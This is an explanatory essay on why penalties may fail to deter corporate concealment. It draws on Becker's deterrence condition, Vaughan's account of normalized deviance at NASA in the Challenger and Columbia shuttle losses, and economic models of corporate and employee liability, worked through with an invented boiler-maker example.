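# Organizational pressure, normalized deviance and the limits of deterring corporate concealment

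## What must be true for a penalty to deter a company from hiding something?

Corporate concealment means keeping material information from a regulator, a board, customers or the public. Information is material when it would change what those people decide, such as whether to approve a product, buy it or take it off the market. Regulators of aircraft, cars, medicines and, more recently, advanced AI models get much of their information from the companies they supervise, so a company may be able to hide a fault for years by not reporting it. Legislatures respond mostly with penalties, on the theory that a company hides a problem only when doing so is profitable, and that a large enough fine, collected often enough, makes it unprofitable.

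That reasoning assumes a lot about how concealment happens. A company's leaders may choose it for the company's sake, or a manager may choose it for his own. Or nobody may choose it, because the people who handled the information had stopped seeing it as a problem.

### Four forms of concealment

The plainest form of concealment is a false statement, as when a company tells a regulator that a part passed a test it had failed. Silence is harder to judge, because a company has no general duty to publish everything it knows. Saying nothing breaks the law only where a rule, contract or earlier statement obliges the company to speak. A company can also delay, reporting the truth only after the approval, share sale or selling season in which it would have mattered. Or it can avoid finding out, by declining to run a test or dropping an inquiry once the early results look bad, so that it has nothing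 to disclose.

These forms of concealment differ in what an investigator can prove. A false statement leaves a document that a prosecutor can compare with the test record. If the company stayed silent, the prosecutor has to show both that it knew and that it had a duty to report. A company accused of delay can reply that it was still checking, which is sometimes true. A company that avoids finding out makes it harder to prove that it knew, and American courts have a partial answer to this. In Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), the US Supreme Court treated a person as knowing a fact if he believed it highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Carelessness about finding out does not meet that test.

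### The deterrence condition

The standard theory of when penalties work comes from the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), he assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from using his time and resources in other ways. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as other people but differ in what they stand to gain or lose. Becker meant the analysis to cover every kind of violation, including tax evasion and white-collar crime.

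In its simplest form the theory gives a condition under which a penalty deters:

**pF > G**

Here *p* is the probability that the authorities detect the violation and make a penalty stick, *F* is the size of the penalty in money, and *G* is what the violator gains compared with obeying the law. The three letters are a later shorthand. Becker's own expression for the value of an offence is more general:

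pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

*Y* is the income from the offence, *f* is the punishment converted into money, and *U* is the offender's utility, meaning how much he values a given sum. With probability *p* he ends up with the income minus the punishment; otherwise he keeps all of it. If he is risk-neutral, a sure loss of $80 million is the same to him as a one-in-five chance of losing $400 million. Utility is then just money, and the expression simplifies to *Y* − *pf*. If *Y* counts only what the offence brings beyond the lawful alternative, the offence stops being profitable once *pf* exceeds *Y*, which is the condition above in different notation. The offender keeps *Y* even if he is caught, so *F* has to include everything that detection costs him, including repayments and repairs as well as the fine.

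Suppose a home boiler manufacturer discovers a leaking valve in one of its models. Telling the regulator would mean a recall, and hiding the leak is worth $50 million to the firm. The chance of detection is 20%, and detection would cost the firm $400 million in all. The expected cost of hiding the leak is therefore 0.2 × $400 million, or $80 million. That is $30 million more than the gain, so a firm that decides by expected cost would disclose the leak. With the other figures unchanged, it would hide the leak if the chance of detection fell below 12.5% or the penalty fell below $250 million.

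Raising the penalty can make up for a lower chance of detection only until the penalty exceeds what the company is worth. Becker concluded that, for risk-neutral offenders, the state should let *p* fall towards zero and raise *f* to compensate, because catching people costs money and fines cost society almost nothing. A 2% chance of a $4 billion penalty, for example, also comes to $80 million. But if the boiler maker is worth $1 billion, its owners can lose no more than that, so their expected cost is only $20 million. This is less than the $50 million gain, so the firm stays silent.

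Becker asked how many offences a society should tolerate, given that enforcement is expensive. If deterrence were the only aim, he observed, the state could raise the probability of conviction close to 1 and set punishments above the offender's gain. Economists since have usually answered his question with a fine equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection, which makes the expected fine equal to the harm. Under this rule, a violation that does $80 million of damage and has a 20% chance of detection would be fined $400 million. The rule is hard to apply to concealment because the hidden fact is often the one needed to estimate the harm.

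### Why the law punishes the company as well

Corporate liability is a company's own legal responsibility for what its employees do in the course of their work. Under US federal criminal law, a company is liable for an offence that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, generally even if company policy forbade it. The Supreme Court upheld this principle in 1909 in a case against the New York Central railroad, whose traffic managers had paid illegal rebates to a sugar shipper.

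The reasons for penalizing the company, and not just the employee, are mostly practical. Few employees could pay a $400 million penalty, and the company usually keeps the gain from the offence. The company also sets the targets, decides who gets promoted and can monitor its staff far more cheaply than a government can, and a penalty gives it a reason to do so. Investigators can sometimes establish that an offence took place but not which of forty people was responsible.

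There is an older dispute about whether any of this justifies *criminal* law, with its language of guilt. *Making Sense of Corporate Criminals* (Thomas, 2019) divides the attempts to justify it into economic, moral and political ones, and recommends the political. On the economic approaches, criminal law, at least for corporations, does not differ in kind from civil or regulatory enforcement, so a corporation's moral status is irrelevant. The deterrence condition is economic in this sense, because it requires only that the company, or somebody in it, respond to the penalty, whether or not a company can deserve blame.

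### The amoral calculator and its rivals

This approach relies on a view of the firm that the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the most widely accepted model of corporate crime. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) describes managers who, under competitive pressure, break the law to reach the organization's goals unless they expect the penalties to exceed the extra benefit to the firm. Vaughan calls them "amoral calculators", a term she takes from Robert Kagan and John Scholz.

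Kagan and Scholz thought the model covered only some cases. From interviews with American regulators and the businesses they inspected, they identified two other reasons why firms break rules. Some firms disagree with a rule on principle, because they find it unreasonable or think it does not fit their plant. Others are incompetent, because they misunderstand the rule or have nobody responsible for making sure they follow it. These explanations suggest that regulators should deter calculators, negotiate with objectors and teach the incompetent. Kagan and Scholz warned that enforcement designed for one kind of firm backfires on another. A penalty can still influence a company that withholds a report because it thinks the reporting rule foolish, since that company has made a choice. The model fits incompetence less well, because a firm that has never understood its duty cannot weigh the fine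 against the benefit of breaking the rule.

Nobody has measured well how many firms fall under each heading. Regulators like to quote Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War. He said that 20% of the regulated will comply with any rule, 5% will try to evade it, and the other 75% will comply as long as they think the 5% will be caught. *Building Better Compliance* points out that Bowles based these figures on experience, not systematic research. According to Simpson and van Rooij's *The Criminology of Regulation* (2026), much of the later thinking about why firms comply came out of criminology.

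Some case evidence is consistent with the view that companies weigh costs and benefits before breaking the law. Vaughan cites Gilbert Geis's study of price-fixing among American makers of heavy electrical equipment, in which executives admitted they had known the collusion was illegal. She also cites documents from the Ford Pinto affair that compared the cost of redesigning a car with a monetary value for the deaths a redesign would prevent. She considers this evidence suggestive but well short of proof, because the researchers had not set out to study decisions and had to rely on accounts given afterwards. She contrasts it with Peter Grabosky's review of seventeen cases of misconduct in public bodies, which found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. Public bodies do not earn profits, however, so the proportion may differ for companies.

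### What the condition takes for granted

In Becker's model, the offender is one person who sees the opportunity, keeps the gain and pays the fine. In a company, a different person or department may do each of these, and Becker's condition for deterrence then works only if several other things are also true.

Somebody has to recognize the violation. An engineer who thinks a test result is acceptable does not consider what hiding it would be worth, so the size of *F* does not affect his decision. The person who recognizes a violation must also bear the penalty or answer to people who do. A fine on the company comes out of the shareholders' money, and the manager who made the decision may lose little of his own. The relevant facts also have to reach whoever decides. Vaughan notes that specialization can prevent this even when nobody is plotting to hide anything. Each employee's act is legitimate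 on its own, but together the acts amount to a violation, and some of those involved do not know it. At the boiler maker, one team might record leak rates, another might log customer complaints and a third might write the file for the regulator. If no one combines this information, the directors will not know there is anything to decide.

Ordinary human error is a lesser problem. Becker said his approach did not assume "perfect knowledge, lightning-fast calculation", and a firm that puts its chance of detection at 15% when the true figure is 20% will still respond to a bigger fine. It also does not matter much that real managers calculate crudely. Vaughan reports research by James March and Zur Shapira in which managers looked at a few key values instead of all possible outcomes, and paid most attention to how bad the worst outcome could be. Habits like these distort a firm's comparison of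 *pF* and *G*, but the firm makes no comparison at all when nobody recognizes a violation.

### Three accounts of how a company comes to conceal

In *firm-level calculation*, the company's leaders weigh the gain against the penalty and choose to conceal. Suppose the boiler maker's directors learn about the valve, and their lawyers put the chance of detection at 10% instead of 20%. The expected cost of silence is now $40 million and the gain is still $50 million, so they vote to say nothing. The directors are acting as amoral calculators, and the textbook remedy applies directly. A penalty above $500 million, or an inspector who doubled the chance of detection, would have changed the vote.

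In *manager-level calculation*, the person deciding whether to disclose has different stakes from the company's. Suppose the chance of detection is again 20%, so the firm would do better to disclose. The head of quality sees the leak results six weeks before the model goes on sale. His bonus depends on the launch date, and he expects to be running another division by the time complaints come in. He labels the results "preliminary" and leaves them out of his summary for the board. On average, his silence costs the company $30 million, and its directors would have disclosed if they had known. The manager is still choosing rationally, and the deterrence condition still applies, but with his own *p*, *F* and *G*, which a fine on the company may barely affect.

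*Normalized deviance* is Vaughan's term, from her study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, for a group coming to accept departures from its own standards, so that nobody in the group sees a violation to weigh. For example, the boiler maker's internal limit for the valve might be a leak of 5 millilitres a minute. One year a batch tests at 6. The engineers investigate, blame a seal, calculate that the boiler is still safe and approve the batch. The next year a batch tests at 7, and they compare it with the 6 they have already accepted. The form that goes to the regulator asks for unresolved anomalies, and the engineers enter none because they believe they have resolved them all.

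The regulator ends up as ignorant as in the other two cases, but here nobody has weighed the penalty. The engineers would have filled in the form the same way whether it was $400 million or $4 billion. The threat of a fine might still persuade the directors to hire an outsider to recheck the valve. Whether that helps depends on whether the outsider takes the limit to be the original 5 or the 7 that the engineers now regard as normal.

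## How do people inside an organization come to see a known problem as acceptable?

The boiler maker's drift from 5 millilitres to 7 is a simplified version of what Vaughan found when she studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. The two rocket boosters that helped lift it off the ground were built in segments, with rubber-like O-rings sealing the joints. On that unusually cold morning, one joint failed to seal, and hot gas burned through the wall of the booster.

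A presidential commission learned that O-rings had been coming back damaged for years before the Challenger launch. It also learned that engineers at Thiokol, which built the boosters for the US space agency NASA, had argued against the launch the night before because of the cold. NASA needed frequent flights to earn money from satellite customers, so most people concluded that its managers were amoral calculators who had knowingly taken a chance and broken safety rules to keep to the schedule.

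### What Vaughan found in NASA's files

Vaughan (2004) writes in *Theorizing disaster* that she first believed this herself. She chose the launch as an example of misconduct and planned to give it one chapter in a book comparing several cases. The chapter grew into a 500-page study, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), in which she concluded the opposite.

She could do this because the commission had asked NASA for every document about the boosters since the start of the shuttle programme, then left the collection in the National Archives. She puts its size at more than 200,000 documents in her 1998 article, but at more than 122,000 pages in her 2004 one. It included transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, and nearly 60% of the interviewees never testified in public. Unlike the researchers who had studied earlier corporate cases, Vaughan could compare later testimony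 with what the same people had written at the time.

She checked the three most controversial rule violations against NASA's own procedures and found that the rules allowed all three. In 1985, for example, after an O-ring had suffered extensive damage, managers placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, then waived it before each of the remaining flights up to the accident. At NASA a waiver was a signed, recorded document granting an exception after an extra engineering review, but the commission's members took "waive" to mean "ignore".

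The phrase "acceptable risk" on the booster charts had also alarmed the commission, and one member, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same phrase on charts for other parts of the shuttle. NASA's procedures required engineers to judge, before every flight, whether the risk remaining in each component was acceptable.

Diane Vaughan blames the Challenger commission's errors on its working conditions. It had three months, so it divided up the work and searched the documents by keyword, which separated memos from the events around them. Of the 15 working engineers who took part in the discussion the night before the launch, it called the seven who had opposed launching and none of those in favour. Anyone who investigates a company after a scandal is likely to collect similarly lopsided evidence, because the outcome has made some documents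 look damning.

Still, the finding that nobody broke a rule is less reassuring than it sounds, because a constraint does little to limit managers who can waive it before every flight.

### From warning to acceptable risk

NASA recovered the space shuttle's boosters from the sea, so engineers could inspect the joints after each mission. When they found damage to an O-ring, they first treated it as a sign that the risk had gone up. They then analysed the damage, usually identified a local cause, fixed it, and calculated that the joint could tolerate damage of that kind, so they classified the joint as an acceptable risk and recommended flying. A safe return seemed to confirm the analysis, and the damage they had just accepted became the precedent for judging the next case. This cycle, which Vaughan calls "an incremental descent into poor judgment", ran from 1977 until the Challenger accident.

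Managers and engineers went through this cycle together and agreed on the results. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves drawn up the charts that justified earlier flights. In a 1977 memo, NASA technician Leon Ray wrote that making "no change" to the joint design was unacceptable. He listed several ways to improve it and later worked on the team that carried them out. The commission emphasized this memo but took it to mean that the design itself was unacceptable.

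Vaughan gives three causes for the pattern, and the first is what the group working on the boosters believed. Nobody had flown a reusable shuttle before, so the group expected to have something to repair after every flight. Most flights had no booster damage, and when damage did appear, it seemed to have a different cause each time. When several flights without damage followed a repair, the problem seemed to be fixed. By the time damage became frequent, the group was used to it. Vaughan thinks the group would have recognized the danger if the damage had appeared all at once or followed an obvious pattern.

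Part of the mistake was statistical. The shuttle programme had completed 24 flights safely before Challenger's last. If a flaw destroys one shuttle in every 25 flights on average, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 0.96 to the power of 24, or about 38%. A run of safe returns is therefore poor evidence that a joint is safe, which is close to what Feynman meant by Russian roulette. Vaughan correctly replies that the engineers relied on analysis as well as luck, but she also reports that they never understood why the boosters were working as they were.

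### Production pressure without a decision to cut corners

Her second cause, the *culture of production*, is a set of beliefs about what normal work looks like. Some came from the engineering profession, where people expect tight budgets and deadlines, routinely trade cost against safety, and look for a design that is good enough. Others came from NASA's history. The Apollo moon programme left a tradition of rigorous, quantitative analysis. Cost and schedule came to matter more after Congress approved the shuttle on the promise that it would fly often and largely pay for itself. NASA also began to contract out much of its technical work, and needed many rules and forms to keep track of it.

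These demands all favored flying. Engineers had numbers to support flying, while their doubts were mostly about things nobody had measured. Measuring them would have required a long, expensive halt to flights. Everyone also followed the procedures, which reassured them that they had reached the right answer.

Vaughan argues that the schedule affected what people noticed and worried about before they decided anything. She does not think anyone decided to put it ahead of safety. One manager on the booster project told her that "on the joints, we were just eroding O-rings." He said he had spent far more time on the parachutes, because a booster whose parachute failed would sink, and boosters were expensive.

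### Structural secrecy

Vaughan's third cause, *structural secrecy*, is meant to explain why people outside the work group failed to step in. The commission suspected that middle managers had hidden the problem, but Vaughan argues that division of labour, hierarchy and specialization keep knowledge from outsiders without anyone intending it. Officials throughout NASA knew that O-rings were coming back damaged, but they did not know how serious the damage was.

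NASA's Flight Readiness Review should have prevented this. People from outside each work group attacked its analysis at four successive levels. At the lowest level, engineers brought thick packages of charts and argued for a day. Vaughan found that by the top level, the material had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and the contradictory data had dropped out. The reviewers could challenge only what the work group presented. External safety inspectors were independent, but they visited infrequently and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers already considered it serious.

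More information would probably not have helped the reviewers, who were already receiving more than they could read. A regulator who relies on a company's summaries is in much the same position. Each person who shortens a report may do so honestly, leaving out what seems minor, but the regulator never hears about the doubts.

### The night before the launch

On the evening of 27 January, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida reconsidered Challenger's launch by telephone because unprecedented cold was forecast. NASA had approved the launch two weeks earlier. Thiokol's engineers recommended against it. They had hurried to finish before midnight, when costly preparations would begin at the launch site, and had faxed their charts without first checking them together. NASA managers spotted errors that contradicted the engineers' argument and challenged the engineers unusually harshly.

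Thiokol's people then left the line to confer. Their senior managers overruled the engineers in private, and the company came back with a recommendation to fly. Nobody at the other two sites knew that the engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people at those sites had been expecting a cancellation.

According to Vaughan, all but one of the Thiokol engineers expected more damage to the O-rings but no catastrophe, and the one who feared a catastrophe had said nothing during the call. Several said afterwards that they had lacked the data to convince NASA, but the data existed. After the accident, two of the commission's investigators charted temperature against damage for all the launches and found a clear correlation. Nobody had done this before the launch. In Vaughan's view, the group had again judged a new anomaly against what it had already accepted, and moved the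 limit accordingly.

### Why a penalty may have nothing to act on

Vaughan's 1998 article turns this history into an argument about punishment:

1. A penalty deters by entering the decision as an expected cost.
2. It can do so only if the person deciding sees the act as a violation, or at least as something that others might treat as one.
3. How people see an act depends on precedents, routines and information that were in place before they began to weigh anything.
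4. Where these have made a departure from the standard look normal, people think they are conforming. They expect benefits from the act and no penalty.
5. A larger penalty therefore leaves their decision unchanged.

Vaughan argues that punishment after the event does not solve the problem either. A company can fire the people responsible, but their successors will face the same targets and inherit the same precedents. A fine may make things worse by adding to the financial pressure that encouraged the departures from the rules. She still thinks punishment is appropriate for holding people to account, but she also wants regulators to change how organizations make decisions.

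The argument is hard to fault if one accepts step 4, but that step is close to a definition of normalized deviance. How often people lose sight of a violation, and how completely, remains an open question. Suppose the boiler maker's engineers faintly suspect that the regulator might object, and put the chance of a penalty at 1%. The firm still gains $50 million from silence. If the engineers decide by the firm's expected cost, they will speak up only if the penalty exceeds $5 billion, which no court could collect because it is five times what the firm was worth in the earlier example. In practice, a group that is barely aware of a violation is about as hard to deter as one that is not aware of it at all.

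NASA did not face a fine over the O-rings, so Challenger is in one way an odd test of penalties. But NASA's staff had stronger reasons than a fine to avoid losing a shuttle, since the crew were colleagues and a disaster would put the whole programme at risk. These reasons did not stop the launch, because the people involved thought a disaster very unlikely. They would have discounted a fine for causing an accident for the same reason. A penalty for failing to report O-ring damage might have worked differently, since the damage was not in doubt.

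### From misjudged risk to illegal concealment

The NASA case is hard to apply to corporate crime because Vaughan found that nobody broke a rule, so there was no violation for a penalty to deter. She writes only that normalization may help to produce real violations elsewhere, and accepts that amoral calculation "undoubtedly" explains many incidents. She suspects that normalization also played a part in the price-fixing and Ford Pinto cases, but that is her interpretation of other people's research.

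Misjudging a risk is different from failing to disclose it. An engineer may honestly believe that a leaking valve is safe and still know that the regulator's form asks for the leak rate. If he leaves the figure out, normalization explains why the leak does not worry him, but not why he omitted the rate. Normalization leads to concealment most easily where a company has to report only what it regards as a problem, such as the boiler maker's "unresolved anomalies". NASA's external safety inspectors depended on the same kind of judgement. A duty to report every leak above 5 millilitres, whatever the engineers think of it, would be much harder to break unknowingly.

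### Culture or power?

The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan explains the launch by culture rather than power. He argued that it went ahead because managers had authority over their engineers and used it. Some of Vaughan's own evidence supports this view. Thiokol's managers overruled their experts while NASA's managers were pressing for a better argument. One engineer told investigators that he should have done everything he could to stop the launch, but that he was "not of that grade structure".

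Dekker and Nyce (2013), in *There is safety in power, or power in safety*, make a similar complaint about safety research in general. They quote Susan Silbey's warning that talk of culture obscures conflicting interests and power, and often ends by making low-ranking workers responsible. They also quote Perrow's earlier remark that accident inquiries often stop at operator error because blaming the design would mean enormous costs and blaming management would threaten the people in charge.

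This disagreement affects what deterrence can do. If the launch followed from shared beliefs, there may have been nobody for a penalty to deter. If it followed from a manager's use of authority, the law could hold that manager responsible.

Vaughan wrote in 1998 that power lay well above the booster group, with top NASA officials, Congress and the White House, and she did not blame low-ranking workers. Political bargains at the top committed the shuttle to routine, economical flight and allowed civilians on board to promote the agency. She holds that these decisions created the conditions for the accident, although the people who made them broke no law and intended no harm.

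That answer works well for the years of drift, when managers and engineers agreed, but less well for the evening before the launch. Thiokol's managers knew they were overruling their own engineers, who had just advised against launching. They may well have believed the launch was safe, but they could see that they were making a choice, and personal liability for it might have made them hesitate.

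Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who had objected most strongly, disliked the book for a related reason. "You make us sound like puppets," he told Vaughan when she sent him the draft. The other participants who read it raised mainly minor points of fact. Their agreement is some evidence for her account, but they had reason to welcome it because it described as a mistake what the commission had judged to be misconduct.

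### Columbia

On 1 February 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up while re-entering the atmosphere. A piece of insulating foam had hit the wing during launch. Engineers had asked for images of the damage, but managers had refused. According to Vaughan's *NASA Revisited*, they had concluded, without adequate data, that the strike would mean repairs after landing and did not endanger the flight. The accident investigation board learned that foam had struck the shuttle on every mission, and that NASA had repeatedly classified the strikes as an acceptable risk without a proper hazard analysis. The board concluded that the same failures in NASA's organization had contributed to the loss of both shuttles.

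Vaughan had ended her 1996 book by warning that budget pressure was back and that history was repeating itself. The warning alone proves little, since the shuttle was dangerous and she gave no date. The similarity between the foam and the O-rings is better evidence, because her theory predicts how a group will handle a recurring fault, and NASA handled the foam that way. The board's finding is not independent confirmation, however, because the board consulted Vaughan as an expert. Both accidents also happened at the same agency.

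Columbia counts against the idea that punishing or replacing individuals is enough. Few of NASA's senior managers from 1986 were still in their posts ten years later, and the agency had already suffered far worse than a fine. Hond (2025), in *This Is Not Normal*, recounts that when Vaughan had lunch with NASA staff after the board published its report, one woman burst into tears and told her, "I can't believe we did this again."

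### When people know that they are breaking the rules

Vaughan's theory is about people who see nothing wrong, but in many corporate scandals, employees know the rule and break it for years without thinking of themselves as criminals. Ashforth and Anand (2003), in *The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations*, explain this with three processes that reinforce each other. An initial corrupt act becomes part of the organization's routine (*institutionalization*), people develop self-serving justifications for it (*rationalization*), and newcomers learn to regard it as permissible or even desirable (*socialization*).

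One year, a manager at the boiler maker might leave a bad test result out of the file for the regulator. The next year, his staff use that file as a template. They tell each other that the regulator's limit is absurdly strict anyway, and when a recruit asks about the missing figure, they say everyone fills in the form this way.

The manager in this example chose to conceal, but the recruit is mainly following a routine. Aizawa (2019), in *Why Corruptions Become Normalized?*, similarly summarizes the theory as corruption that begins with leaders and then becomes embedded. An investigator who arrived in the fifth year and interviewed only the staff could easily conclude that nobody had ever chosen to conceal anything. Deception can also be present from the start. Jenkins and Delbridge studied a company where it had always been central to commercial success and employees accepted lying as part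 of the work.

This theory differs from Vaughan's on rationalization. People make excuses for conduct they suspect is wrong, whereas Vaughan thinks many offenders never define what they do as wrong. An employee with an excuse still knows there is a rule, so a penalty could deter him if he thought he was likely to receive it. The frauds at Enron, WorldCom and Parmalat seem to be cases of rationalization. *Business as usual*, a review article on the spread of corruption in organizations, describes them as mostly involving the knowing cooperation of many employees who were otherwise upstanding members of their communities.

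People also break rules knowingly because they cannot do the job otherwise. Catino (2026), in *Inevitable violations?*, gives the example of British Rail, which prohibited workers from standing between the wagons they were coupling while either was moving. Many couplings were too short to connect when the buffers were fully extended, so the best way to join them was to stand between the wagons as they eased together. The workers knew the rule but came to think that breaking it did no great harm.

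Catino concludes from two further cases, one in railway maintenance and one in the promotion of Italian judges, that punishment alone is not enough to reduce violations of this type. The organization also has to bring its rules into line with the work. He leaves out planned crimes such as fraud, but his conclusion could still apply to concealment when a company must report more than its staff can check by the deadline and they fill the gaps with guesses.

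Nobody knows how common any of these patterns is. Vaughan conceded in 1998 that little research connected normalization with actual violations, and Catino's contribution, nearly three decades later, also consists of case studies. Researchers tend to choose organizations where something has already gone wrong, so they rarely see the groups that rightly accepted a small departure, or that noticed the drift and stopped. To compare those groups with the failures, researchers would need records as complete as NASA's from companies that never had a disaster, and such companies have little reason to share them.

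## Why can a penalty on the firm fail to reach the manager who decides?

People in a group that no longer sees its conduct as a violation don't weigh the penalty for it. The head of quality at the boiler maker, who keeps the leak results from his board, does weigh the penalty, but a fine on the company can influence him only through what the company would then do to him.

His version of the deterrence condition has more terms than the firm's, because several things must happen before he pays anything. Somebody has to detect the concealment. He has to be still at the company when they do, and the company has to trace the decision to him. The threat deters him only if

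**p × s × b × L > g**

Here *p* is the probability of detection, as before, *s* is the chance that the manager is still at the company, and *b* is the chance that the company then blames him. *L* is what he would lose in pay, prospects and reputation if blamed, and *g* is what he gains by hitting the target. The company's own penalty, *F*, does not appear.

Some invented figures illustrate the problem. Hitting the launch target is worth $150,000 to the manager in bonus and promotion, and blame would cost him $600,000. The chance of detection is 20%, the same as for the firm. There is a 50% chance that he will still be at the company by then, and if he is, a 30% chance that it will blame him and not a supplier, a subordinate or nobody in particular. He therefore has a 3% chance of losing $600,000, an expected cost of $18,000. On average, he gains $132,000 by staying silent, while his employer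 loses $30 million.

Suppose a legislature multiplies the company's penalty by ten, from $400 million to $4 billion. The manager's expected cost is still $18,000 unless the company changes its controls in response or goes bankrupt. The boiler maker is worth only $1 billion, so the new penalty would close it, and everyone still working there would lose their jobs whether or not anyone had blamed them. But even if losing his job cost the manager the full $600,000, his expected loss would be 0.2 × 0.5 × $600,000, or $60,000.

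| Change (illustrative figures) | Detected | Within reach | Blamed | Manager's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 50% | 30% | $18,000 |
| Tenfold fine on the firm, same controls, firm survives | 20% | 50% | 30% | $18,000 |
| Certain detection | 100% | 50% | 30% | $90,000 |
| Better tracing of blame, and recovery of money from leavers | 20% | 100% | 90% | $108,000 |
| Both of those, with detection doubled | 40% | 100% | 90% | $216,000 |

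Only the last row exceeds $150,000. To deter the manager, the chance of losing the $600,000 has to be above 25%, and no single change raises it that far. If detection were certain, he would still have a 50% chance of having left by then and, if he had stayed, a 70% chance of escaping blame. If blame were certain and leaving gave him no protection, he would still have an 80% chance of going undetected. The calculation assumes that he is risk-neutral and that he weighs a loss in five years the same as a loss today. A cautious manager might disclose at lower odds, and an impatient one would need higher odds.

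The usual argument for corporate liability is that directors who fear a large fine will make managers more likely to face consequences for wrongdoing. But directors may be unable to do this, because a company can take only so much from an employee. They may also be unwilling, since a company that investigates its own staff can end up paying more than if it hadn't.

### What a company can take from an employee

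Economists have generally advised making a company pay damages equal to the harm it causes, so that it takes the right amount of care and its prices reflect the harm. Shavell (1997) pointed out in *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability* that a company may be unable to pass this incentive on to its staff, because usually the worst it can do is dismiss them. The operator at the controls of a nuclear power plant could cause hundreds of millions of dollars in injuries but lose little more than his wages.

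A company can give an employee more to lose by paying him above the market rate, which economists call an efficiency wage. In Shavell's example, the operator's market wage is $50,000, and paying him $70,000 benefits the company if the extra care he takes to keep the job cuts its expected liability by more than $20,000. A wage of $120,000 might be better still for society, because the extra pay only moves money from the company to the operator. This is a reason to set damages above the harm, to push the company into paying more. But high wages also raise the price of electricity above what it costs society to produce, so customers buy too little, which is a reason to set damages below the harm. Shavell shows that either effect can be larger.

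In his model the company cannot observe how careful an employee is. It sees only whether an accident happens, and pays less if one does. As the damages rise, the company's response goes through three stages:

1. At first the company widens the gap between the two wages dollar for dollar with the damages, and the employee takes as much care as the company wants.
2. Past a certain threshold, the employee already gets nothing after an accident. The company could widen the gap only by paying him more than he could earn elsewhere, and the saving does not yet justify the expense. Higher damages leave his level of care exactly where it was.
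3. Past a second threshold, the company starts to pay above the market rate. The employee takes more care again, but still less than the company would choose if it could control him directly.

In the second stage, a legislature could raise the penalty on the company without changing how the employee behaves. Shavell considered his results mainly theoretical, because a government would seldom know enough to calculate the best level of damages, and because damages above the harm would make other employees take excessive precautions. In practice, he still advised setting damages equal to the harm.

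The model is about carelessness, but the same reasoning applies to concealment if we replace the effort a careless employee saves with the bonus a dishonest one collects. Influencing the head of quality through extra pay would be expensive. With only a 3% chance of losing the money, he would need more than $5 million at stake before $150,000 stopped being worth the risk. The company would also have to pay everyone in a similar post, since it cannot know which of them will one day have something to hide. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) makes this second objection to high wages in general.

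They add that high wages do not deter people who expect to lose their jobs anyway. A manager who will be fired for missing the launch has little more to lose by hiding the leak, even if his salary is high. In the condition above, the threat of dismissal for missing the target raises *g* by the value of the job to him. A company that applies production pressure this way weakens its main sanction against concealment.

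### Why the state might punish the employee itself

If a company cannot take enough from an employee, the state may be able to take more. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, give an example in which an accident does $500,000 of harm. The chance of an accident is 4% if an employee is careless and 1% if he takes care. Taking care therefore prevents $15,000 of expected harm and costs him the equivalent of $2,000 in effort. He will take the job only if he expects at least $30,000 after subtracting the cost of his effort.

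The harshest penalty this company can impose on an employee after an accident is to pay him nothing. To keep a careful employee on those terms, it has to offer him $32,323 if there is no accident. But a careless employee would collect that wage 96% of the time, for an expected $31,030, and would avoid the effort of taking care. This leaves him $1,030 better off than if he were careful, so he is careless, and the company's costs, including damages, come to $50,000 for each unit he produces.

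Now suppose the state also fines the employee $100,000 after an accident. The company must pay him $33,333 to compensate him for the risk. With this wage he still clears $30,000 if he is careful, but only $28,000 if he is not, so he takes care. The company's costs fall to $38,000, or to $37,000 if the state deducts his fine from the company's damages. A company with limited power over its staff may therefore gain when the state threatens to punish its employees.

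Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can collect money from an employee that the company cannot. Someone who does not pay a criminal fine may go to jail, so he has good reason to borrow from friends and relatives. A company suing a former employee has to find his assets first. Where even a fine is too small, Polinsky and Shavell consider prison, but only for employees who fall below a set standard of care. If the courts applied the standard accurately, employees would meet it and the state would not have to imprison anyone. They acknowledge that courts make mistakes, and that employees who fear being wrongly found at fault could become overcautious or avoid useful work.

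They also consider fining the company more. They argue that once it expects to pay for all the harm it causes, it is already doing what it can to control its staff, and a bigger fine gives it no new power over them, though they add in a footnote that it might persuade the company to pay efficiency wages or spend more on monitoring. This matters for the boiler maker, which would blame the right manager only 30% of the time and could presumably do better if it spent more on finding out who decided what.

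Polinsky and Shavell recognized that an employee might escape blame because he had hidden what he did or because he belonged to a team whose members' responsibilities were hard to separate. The penalty then has to be larger to make up for that chance. With a 30% chance of blame, it would have to be more than three times as large, and few employees could pay that. In 1993 Polinsky and Shavell thought even chief executives were unlikely to be worth several million dollars, except perhaps at very large companies. Executive pay has risen a great deal since then, so lack of money probably protects senior managers less than it did. It still protects the middle managers who handle test results. Buell (2017), in *Criminally Bad Management*, also thinks civil liability and pay arrangements have limited effects on how managers behave.

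One of their conclusions applies to accidents but not to deliberate concealment. They would deduct the employee's fine from the company's damages because the company has already paid for it through higher wages. Arlen and Kraakman note that a company that does not profit from an offence has no reason to compensate its staff for penalties they can avoid by obeying the law. The state can therefore fine a manager who hides test results without reducing what the company owes.

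### When looking for wrongdoing costs more than it saves

To blame the right manager more often, a company has to look for what its managers have hidden. In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, Arlen (1994) argued that ordinary corporate liability can discourage a company from looking, because the company is liable even for offences it tried to prevent and later reported.

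An internal search deters some offences, which reduces the penalties the company can expect, but it also makes the authorities more likely to find out about the rest. Prosecutors can demand the company's records, and American companies cannot refuse on the ground of self-incrimination. Employees who learn what the search found may also go to a regulator. Arlen and Kraakman mention the investment firm Princeton Newport, where the government took evidence of alleged wrongdoing from the firm's own documents and its recordings of traders' telephone calls.

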